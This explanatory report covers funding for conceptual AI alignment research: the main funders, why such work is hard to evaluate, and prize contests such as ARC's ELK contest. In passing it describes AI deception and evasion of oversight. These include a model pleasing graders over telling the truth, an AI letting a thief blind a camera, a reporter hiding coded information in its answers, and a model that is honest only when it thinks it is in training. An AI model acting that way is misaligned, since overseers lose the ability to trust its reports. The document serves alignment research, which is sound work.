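# How Conceptual Alignment Research Has Been Funded, and How It Fared

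## Conceptual alignment research and its funders

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, and the research field that works on it. The problem is hard because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out their behavior line by line, and a system can learn to score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a chatbot that has learned to please its graders may look the same as one that has learned to tell the truth, until the truth would displease the graders. With a weak system, the result is a bad answer. Alignment researchers worry most about systems more capable than the people overseeing them, which could pursue an unintended goal in ways that nobody can correct.

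Alignment research falls into two broad kinds. Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect existing models and report measurements. Conceptual alignment researchers work mainly through argument, definition and mathematics, and ask what it would mean for an advanced system to be safe. adamShimi (2021) divided the field roughly this way in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*.

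A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues is a clear example of empirical work. They trained language models further on computer code with security holes and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Anyone with a model and the training data can repeat the experiment and measure the result. By contrast, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues involved no experiment. They asked what happens if training, while searching for a system that performs well, finds one that runs its own search in pursuit of a goal of its own. They named such systems, distinguished the system's goal from the goal of its training, and gave arguments about when the two would diverge.

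*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes both papers among its examples of the two kinds of work. Carlsmith draws the line a little differently, by how other people check the research rather than how its authors produce it. In his sense, research is conceptual when neither experiment nor formal proof can settle whether it is right, so people have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity does not count, because predictions and mathematics could test it, and a checkable theorem belongs with ordinary science. Yet his examples of conceptual alignment research include heavily mathematical papers. The two usages are closer in practice than they look, because a proof can show that a theorem follows from a definition of, say, an agent, but not that the definition captures what matters about a future AI system. A funder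 has to judge that too.

The line between conceptual and empirical work also shifts over time. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Carlsmith classifies the proposal as conceptual work, but notes that better models have since made ideas of this type easier to test. Much conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy, according to *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), a plan by the AI safety company Conjecture for bringing new people into this kind of research.

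### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, the most mathematical branch of conceptual research, seeks a theory of agents, their goals and their reasoning. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. One of its questions is how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

Textbook decision theory avoids this question by placing the agent outside the world, like a person playing a video game. The agent picks the available action *a* with the highest expected value, which is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *o* if it takes *a*, and U(*o*) is how much it values *o*. The formula treats *a* as a free choice. But an AI system is a program on a computer inside the world it reasons about, and its action is a fact about that world, determined by its code and inputs.

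The problem appears in a simple case where a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The program has access to its own code. It tries to prove what it would receive for each choice, then makes the choice with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it finds a proof that it will take the $5. Then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is also true, because in ordinary logic any if-statement with a false first half counts as true. The program therefore takes the $5, which makes the proof correct. No step breaks the rules of logic, and Löb's theorem shows that a program of this kind can find such a proof. The program lacks a sound way to work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do.

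A related question is how confident an agent with limited time to reason should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a formal answer in 2016. Much of this work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

### Whose money, and who decides

Conceptual researchers have no product to sell, and many work outside universities. They have depended on a handful of funders, which differ a good deal in who can approve funding.

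The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants. They usually find projects through their own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of funders. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 update from Coefficient Giving, says a typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigated it. For goals that are hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another.

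The sums are very large. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. They are a poor guide to the money available for conceptual work, though. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million, and that category takes in experimental work as well. (Transformer, a news outlet, gets most of its own funding from the same source.)

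The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. It pooled money from large and small donors to make small grants, many of them to individuals. Over its lifetime it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A small group of fund managers, who spent most of their time on research or running organizations, scored the applications, decided which to fund, and published their reasons for many of the decisions. When the independent researcher John Wentworth received $35,000 in 2021, four of the six managers had given his request the highest possible score, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). The people able to judge conceptual work were often the applicants' own colleagues, and in the same round Hubinger, then a guest manager,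 did not vote on a researcher he was mentoring.

The LTFF closed in the summer of 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head explained that the managers thought their other work was more valuable, that other funders had moved into small grants, and that unusual grants created legal and reputational trouble for the parent charity. The managers did not pass the name on because, in the head's view, the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, was used to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with full-time staff.

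The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It chooses grants through a method called the S-process, in which a panel of recommenders reads the applications. For each application, a recommender enters a curve that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each. Software combines the two sets of curves into a list of grants. The recommenders argue and revise their curves along the way, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. Under SFF's 2026 rules, individual researchers can apply only through a fiscal sponsor, an organization with charity status that receives the money on their behalf.

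Under this method, a project needs only a few recommenders who rate it highly and whom the funder trusts, not a majority. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, for example, PIBBSS, a fellowship program that brings scholars from other fields into alignment, received a recommendation of $1,014,000. Three recommenders on one track accounted for $1,002,000 of it, and the six on the main track accounted for the other $12,000. Five recipients in or close to agent foundations (the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, Wentworth, and Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell) together got about $1.5 million, a little over 4 percent of the round's $34.33 million.

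In 2026 Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager, opened a version of the S-process to any donor who gives away $100,000 or more a year. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets, and none of them can veto another's grant (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF all planned to contribute to the first round, which Habryka expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

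Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a public website where donors and applicants can see every proposal. It is best known for regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to a chosen person, who alone decides which projects to fund. As a result, some decisions take only days. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Manifund's 2025 total at about $6 million across 234 grants, so the average grant was even smaller than the LTFF's.

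Governments became a substantial source of funding in 2025, when the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK alignment project* (2026). The money comes from public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia and from companies including Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The journalist Tom Quinn put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million. The institute selects the projects, and OpenAI stated that its contribution does not influence the process and only allows more of the vetted projects to go ahead. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million. Eligible subjects include computational complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, an unusually broad range for an alignment funder.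 Grantees can also discuss ideas with a researcher from the institute's alignment team.

Canada's part is modest so far. Brooks (2026) reported four new projects in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. A second British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds mathematical safety work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a specification.

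### A short chronology, 2013 to 2026

- 2013 to 2016: MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and made its first grant to MIRI the following year.
- 2017 to 2021: Small grants grew. The LTFF started in 2017 and SFF in 2019. Asya Bergal, who became the LTFF's chair in 2021, recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it gave away about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020. The round it paid out in April 2021 came to $1.65 million by itself.
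- 2022: New programs appeared, among them PIBBSS and the ELK contest, which offered prizes for proposed solutions to one stated problem. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a major new source of money for AI safety.
- 2023: Funding ran short. Manifund opened the same year.
- 2024: MIRI, which had turned toward policy and public communication, closed its agent foundations team. Other conceptual programs shrank or ended around this time.
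- 2025: The UK launched the Alignment Project.
- 2026: Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it.

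## What makes this research hard to evaluate

A funder who calls conceptual alignment research hard to evaluate could mean at least five things. Perhaps nobody can tell whether the work makes progress on the real problem. Its value may not be clear for years. The few people competent to judge it may disagree. The output may not be a paper. Or the researchers may keep the work secret. These obstacles often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a longer grant helps when the value of the work takes years to show, but not when the work is secret.

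### No ground truth for progress

Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. In parts of machine learning, by contrast, researchers try to improve a single number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In most empirical science, researchers must also judge what an experiment means and which one to run next, but further experiments and mathematics keep correcting those judgments. Carlsmith grants that thinking provides some signal and that philosophy has made progress, but he considers the human record of judging conceptual work fairly weak because disagreements are so widespread and last so long.

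Alignment research is also hard to evaluate because the most informative experiment is too dangerous to run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the real test is whether a powerful system acts against people's wishes once they deploy it, and by then it may be too late to fix the mistake. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as a model's honesty on a test, and have to judge how well these predict the system's behavior when the stakes are real. People who work on making models more capable rarely have this problem, because they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

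In the comments under his post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Wentworth compared alignment with cancer research. If a government spends heavily on cancer research and most of the money goes to useless projects, clinical trials still identify some treatments that work. Alignment has no equivalent of a trial, so a large amount of bad work could come to set the standards by which the field judges itself. Wentworth concluded that he would prefer no funding to government funding.

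One critic replied that Wentworth's own research looks more like pure mathematics than cancer research, and that France does very well in mathematics by paying for many permanent posts. Another commenter answered that readers can check everything in a mathematics paper, whereas the relevance of the mathematics in alignment research remains in doubt.

The discussion then turned to whether checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. For many problems it is, but one commenter relayed a counterexample from Wentworth. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

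### Delay

Sometimes an idea can be tested only after its grant has ended. The 2018 debate proposal, for example, became easier to test only as models improved. A funder who reviewed it after a year would have had little to judge besides its arguments.

Recognition can be slow in ordinary science too. The World Economic Forum (2016) described a study of the roughly 11 percent of papers that combined existing knowledge in unprecedented ways. These papers often went a long time with few citations, so an evaluator who counted citations early would have undervalued them. Delay is a bigger problem in alignment, because a theory whose value becomes clear only after dangerous systems exist may come too late to use.

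### Few judges, who disagree

In Carlsmith's experience, some people think conceptual research is basically the only alignment research that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. Two reviewers from these camps would disagree about most applications regardless of what was in them.

Reviewers disagree a good deal even in established fields. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg et al., 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances of the review. Reliability averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Earlier studies had found values between 0.17 and 0.37 for a single reviewer, which means a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to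 reach 0.75. Few funders could find 15 people qualified to judge a proposal in agent foundations, and many of those people would be colleagues of the applicant.

Better reviewers may not resolve the disagreement. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, while ambiguity in particular applications accounted for much more.

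How a funder combines reviewers' scores also matters. Science agencies usually take a simple average, which works against novel ideas because reviewers tend to disagree about them, according to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader's *Choose Your Moments* (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method avoids this problem because a few enthusiastic recommenders are enough to get a proposal funded.

Agreement among reviewers would not settle the matter either, because a whole field can share the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but reviewers of conceptual alignment work have no such experiments to expose a mistaken assumption they share.

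### Outputs that are not papers, and secrecy

Conceptual researchers produce definitions, descriptions of how an AI system might go wrong, criticisms of other people's plans and new research agendas. Some of this work appears in papers, but much of it appears in blog posts or conversations between colleagues, which journals don't review and citation databases don't cover.

Sometimes the result of this research is a change in what other people understand. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy a system while the problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the system anyway. Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also expects funders to overlook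 the problems that leaders overlook.

The same word applies to research. Illegible research is research whose value an outside funder cannot reliably judge from its visible outputs. A commenter asked Dai for concrete examples of illegible problems and suspected that people had neglected many of them for good reason. Dai responded with a list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), and admitted to some hopelessness about ever making all of them clear to the relevant people. From outside, a funder cannot easily tell a neglected problem that matters from one that people ignore because it does not. (Whether illegible work deserves money at all is a separate dispute.)

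Some researchers choose to withhold results because a better theory of how agents reason could also help someone build more capable and more dangerous systems. Under Dai's post, one commenter argued that this fear had harmed the field more, through missed ideas, than it had slowed AI, and another disagreed. Secrecy leaves funders with fewer people who can judge the work, because outsiders cannot read it and the insiders who can are usually the researchers' friends or colleagues.

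### Three test cases

Suppose a mathematician proves that any agent fitting a certain definition will let people switch it off. Other mathematicians can check the proof, but not whether a future AI system will fit the definition. A funder who sends them the paper will therefore get a clear and unanimous answer about whether the proof is correct, and may mistake it for an answer about how future AI systems will behave.

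Suppose a researcher argues convincingly that a popular safety method will fail on advanced systems. The paper by Bowkis and colleagues comes close to this. They run no experiment, and argue that a leading plan, to have AI agents do alignment research, could produce persuasive but badly wrong assessments of whether a system is safe. If readers accept such an argument, they avoid a mistake, but that leaves little for a funder to count. The people who know the criticized method best may also have built their careers on it. But anyone can read the argument, so a funder can pay several people to look for flaws in it.

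An unpublished agenda presents all five obstacles at once. Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. For example, someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Outsiders cannot read an unpublished agenda, so a funder can judge only the process, based on the researchers' past work, their references and what they are willing to say in private. Researchers who are new to the field, or whose earlier work was also secret, can offer little of this evidence.

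### What poor judgment costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the funder's ability to judge. Suppose a funder scores a large pool of applicants and picks the top 10 percent. Let *s* be the standard deviation of true quality among the applicants, a measure of how widely they differ. Let *r* be the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a lottery. Assume that score and quality jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The scores of those picked then average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of score predicts *r* × *s* of extra quality. So the expected quality of those picked exceeds the average applicant's by:

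1.755 × *r* × *s*

The gain is 1.58 *s* with *r* = 0.9 and 0.53 *s*, a third as much, with *r* = 0.3. About seven of every ten people the better judge picks belong in the top tenth, compared with about two for the weaker judge and one for a lottery. The better judge could accept 64 percent of applicants and still do as well, on average, as the weaker judge who accepts 10 percent.

The Norwegian figures suggest an upper limit for *r*, because a score cannot correlate with quality more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. For a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.29, a value from one of the earlier studies, *r* is at most 0.54. At reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, the maximum is between 0.71 and 0.81. A score reaches its maximum only if everything the reviewers agree on is real quality, which is doubtful for conceptual work. Mathematicians' scores for the theorem, for example,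 could have a reliability close to 1 and a correlation with its value for alignment close to 0.

The bell curve also leaves out the possibility that a few projects are worth more than all the others combined. The outcome would then depend on whether the funder's scores identify those few, and reviewers seem to find that hard. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time about whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time about the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap probably comes from the scale, because fundable scores covered a narrow range. Still, the result suggests that reviewers are more reliable at rejecting poor applications than at ranking good ones.

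### Evidence from science funding

Economists have studied whether ordinary funders discourage risky research. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined which of 103,164 grant cycles at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, led to renewal between 1980 and 2015. On all four of their measures of risk, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth. The gap was largest for research that disrupted existing knowledge, at 11.1 percentage points (a relative decline of 24.4 percent), and smallest for research that stood out from what others in the field were studying, at 4.0 points.

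Novelty alone was associated with higher renewal rates, so reviewers apparently liked new topics but disliked risk. But the penalty for risk was larger in novel areas and for inexperienced investigators, and many applicants in conceptual alignment are inexperienced and work in such areas. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that risk caused the rejections. The economists also allow that some penalty may be sensible. As part of their evidence that it was too large, they found that among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often.

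Pressure from funders also affects what scientists work on. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding program, in which 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them.

The best evidence for patient funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biologists. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years and paid for a defined project. HHMI appointed a person, usually for five years, let them change direction, and reviewed them leniently the first time. It gave those it dropped two more years of money while they looked for other support. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group drawn from 393 winners of early-career prizes, who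 relied mainly on NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before appointment and also tracked how each scientist's output changed.

The HHMI program raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by an estimated 96 percent. HHMI scientists also published an estimated 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

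HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so unmeasured differences in talent could explain part of the result, and its generous budgets may explain more. Applying the result to alignment also requires caution, because HHMI could be patient when it had good evidence about whom to trust. Its juries looked for scientists who had already published a major independent paper, and treated earlier federal grants as a sign that they could run a laboratory. A funder of conceptual alignment research can copy the five-year appointment much more easily than the selection process. In practice, stipend grants in this field have usually lasted six to twelve months.

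### What funders pay for, and who judges

Funding mechanisms differ in what the money buys, who decides whether it is worth buying, and when they decide.

| Mechanism | What it pays for | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | An answer to a stated problem | A panel of judges | After the work |
| Stipend grant | A person's time | Fund managers | Before the work, and again at renewal |
| Regranting | Usually time, sometimes a new organization | One chosen individual | Before the work |
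| Fellowship | Entry to the field | Program staff and mentors | At admission |
| Incubator | Entry to the field, through a new agenda or organization | Program staff, then outside funders | At admission, and when the program ends |
| Open call | Time on a proposed project | The funder's staff and outside experts | Before the work |
| Long-term support or a very large grant | An organization | The funder's staff, then the organization's leaders | Before the work, and again at renewal |

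With a prize, funders can wait to judge work until they can read it. Prizes suit problems that can be stated clearly in advance, though judges still have to recognize a good answer. Every other mechanism requires someone to bet on people, sometimes quite informally. In the discussion of the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a respondent guessed that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers explicitly calculated a grant's expected value 5 to 20 percent of the time. Each manager decided whether to do so.

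Grantmakers who find it hard to judge people can also end up favoring organizations. A commenter under Wentworth's post calculated that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000, compared with $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. He suggested that a well-known organization might get $1 million more easily than an individual could get $10,000, since both grants take similar effort to process and the organization is easier to trust. Someone else objected that the deciding factor is whether the grantmakers know the applicant, and the first commenter agreed that this was a better way to put it. Under either explanation, a newcomer whose idea is hard to evaluate is at a disadvantage.

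### What counts as sustaining the work

If nobody can reliably measure the value of conceptual research, nobody can rank these mechanisms by the value they produced. It is possible to ask whether they sustained the work, meaning whether they kept people doing it. Four measures help:

- Whether the mechanism continued. A program can close because its donors or staff left, so closure alone does not show that it failed.
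- Whether the people it funded stayed in conceptual work, or moved to empirical research, policy or jobs outside the field. Some of those who stayed would have done so without the money. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the money and what would have happened without it.
- Whether the work moved toward measurable questions. A researcher can keep the same job and the same funder while gradually taking up problems that are easier to report on. That may be a sound response to new evidence, or simply to what funders reward.
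- What it cost, in total and, where the figures allow, for each year of a researcher's time or each answer that judges accepted.

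## Prizes for answers to stated problems

Between 2017 and 2026, funders ran at least five prize contests for conceptual alignment research. The first accepted any good work on alignment. The next few offered prizes for progress on particular unsolved problems, with a handful of researchers judging whether entries had made any. The latest awards most of its money based on scores computed automatically.

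### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to January 2019, with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They set no particular problem. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018), the three announced six winners and said the first round had gone so well that they had tripled the total payout from the planned $5,000 to $15,000.

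Interest then fell, with the four rounds drawing 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to a history of the prize on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The rounds had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners, who shared $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000 respectively, or $60,000 in total. Entries fell even though the average payout per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last.

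The quality of the winning work stayed high. In the last round, one of the two first prizes went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. But Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019) that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. The organizer who had suggested closing it argued in the comments that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that the prestige of winning would shrink along with the number of entries. The organizer added that the main burden was the organizers' time, and that running a project that wasn't growing was no fun.

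Some readers thought the prize had a deeper flaw in that it paid for work that would have happened anyway. One had lost interest because most winners seemed to be established people who would have done the same research without the prize. Another could not find any winner with a full-time project outside alignment. A winner from the third round replied that they had developed their winning idea in their spare time, perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week, alongside coursework and research on molecule design.

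Vanessa Kosoy's essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, a program in agent foundations that builds on the mathematics of machine learning, is another exception. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave it the $7,500 first prize in the third round. Kosoy commented that the essay would probably have come much later or not at all without the prize, citing a usual reluctance to publish anything without substantial theorems. So the prize did have a counterfactual effect, but here it was to get an existing researcher to explain an agenda in plain terms.

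One commenter argued that a year was too short a trial, because if a few people produce most of the valuable research, newcomers need time to notice that the money keeps coming and to become good enough to win it. In the commenter's view, the organizers would have had to promise years of prizes in advance. The organizer instead concluded from the discussion that beginners need small, gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better than a competition.

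### The diamond in the vault

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021. Its first major report described a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It controls so many sensors and mechanical devices that people cannot follow its plans in detail. They can only watch the system's prediction of what the vault's camera will record, and approve a plan if the diamond is still visible at the end. A plan that let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera would pass. The system predicted the video correctly, so the information that the camera would be blocked must be somewhere in its calculations. Solving ELK means finding a way to train a system to report such facts honestly.

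The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train it only on cases where they know the right answer, and two very different reporters would score perfectly on those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the calculations imply about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when something has fooled the person, and by definition nobody can label those cases correctly. If the human simulator is simpler, training will tend to produce it.

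ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game between two players. A builder proposes a training method that should favor the direct translator. A breaker describes a possible world in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker does not have to show that this world is likely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. Many ideas fail within a day, so researchers get quick feedback, which conceptual work usually lacks.

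### How the judges decided

The rules of the contest, which ran in January and February 2022, came from this game. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), entrants had to propose a method that survived every counterexample published so far. A proposal won at least $5,000 if the judges needed something new to break it. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC could also add counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to survive those too.

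The most popular family of proposals shows how the test worked. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes the moves:

- Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary, since the direct translator can tell apart two worlds that look the same on camera. But a human simulator could vary its answers at random. That counterexample was already on the list, so the best of these proposals got only an honorable mention and $1,000.
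- Others suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system reconstruct the first system's calculations, which random answers would not do. But a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in the wording of its answers, like a code. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, and again gave $1,000.
- Stronger versions limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency. To break these, the judges had to suppose that a reporter could hide its code in its answers about things no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. This was a substantial new assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

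Sam Marks, who received $20,000, proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the situation barely changes. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might cover the camera faster and faster, until he does so between two frames of video. The direct translator would give nearly the same answers for the last two thefts, which are almost identical, but the human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe." ARC's counterexample was that the system might store its picture of the world as sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

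Under this test, ARC only had to decide whether its own researchers could already break a proposal, not how valuable the proposal was. That is easier to judge, but it measures a proposal against what a few people had thought of by early 2022. ARC also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned that some proposals that did not win a prize contained interesting ideas.

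### What an entrant could expect to earn

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) reports that ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded a total of $70,000 to 8 people, although it lists only 7 names. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. No proposal earned the $50,000 prize.

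Dividing the total by the number of proposals gives an average return of about $1,390. The return per hour depends on how long a proposal took:

$274,000 ÷ 197 ÷ 25 hours ≈ $56 an hour

Twenty-five hours is a reasonable guess for how long someone new to the problem needed to produce a proposal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported spending 20 to 30 hours, including the time to read the report. He had almost no formal technical education but had often discussed AI safety with Christiano. His proposals would have won $15,000, or $500 to $750 an hour, but he could not accept a prize because he sat on ARC's board. One experienced researcher needed only about five hours to become familiar with the report and one more to produce a proposal.

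Most entrants earned far less than the average, because 141 of the 197 proposals (72 percent) earned nothing. Early entrants did better. If the final total includes the first round, their proposals earned $2,333 each on average, and later ones about $1,220. A co-author of the ELK report who did not work at ARC had estimated that someone like them would need 20 hours for an even chance at $5,000, or an expected $125 an hour. In practice, 16 percent of proposals won a prize.

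If every entrant spent 25 hours, the $274,000 in prizes paid for about 4,900 hours of work, or two and a half years of full-time work, at about $56 an hour. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of $42,000 would pay for six to twelve months of one person's time at $21 to $42 an hour. The prizes therefore cost more per hour, though ARC reached far more people with them. Each winning proposal cost about $8,600, plus the time that ARC, which had two researchers, spent reading the other 165.

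### What the contest was for

A major purpose of ARC's contest, according to its rules, was to help people understand ELK well enough to start contributing. Solving ELK was not ARC's main reason for running it. The rules encouraged "dumb" questions, and entrants could send in a rough outline and hear whether it was likely to qualify. ARC also hoped to find people to hire, and worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

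The contest was a modest success as a source of ideas. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that its researchers had not seen. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. The contest also encouraged at least one newcomer, who had joined LessWrong about a month earlier and wrote in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that an early award made them want to try harder.

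The clearest recruiting success is Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Hilton later joined ARC and by 2026 was its vice president of research. Other winners moved toward experiments. Marks later studied the internal workings of language models at Anthropic. Beth Barnes, who won with Nate Thomas, led ARC's work on testing what existing models can do, and that work became a separate organization, METR.

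None of this shows what the prize caused. Many of the winners, including Demski and several researchers at DeepMind, already worked on alignment, so the complaint about the earlier prize also applies to the people this one rewarded. It applies less to their work, because few people would have spent that winter looking for answers to ARC's counterexamples without the contest, whereas the AI Alignment Prize could reward an essay its author had planned to write anyway.

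### Where the ELK problem stands

No one has found a method that survives every counterexample. After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a mathematical question it considered central to ELK and released a paper on it, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot calculate exactly by assuming that two things are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. ARC wanted precise rules for this kind of reasoning so that researchers could use them to explain what a neural network does. ARC still cites the ELK report as the description of its high-level agenda in a job advertisement titled *Researcher*.

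In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains how the current work would help. If researchers understood why a model gives accurate answers during training, they could predict when it would stop, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano rates below even odds. Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

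### The AI Alignment Awards

In late 2022 another team tried to bring newcomers into the field with two contests funded by Open Philanthropy. One was about goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of a video game level may run to the end of the level even after someone moves the coin. The other was about the shutdown problem, how to build a capable system that lets people turn it off. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) offered up to $100,000 for a proposal but said most prizes would probably be between $1,000 and $20,000.

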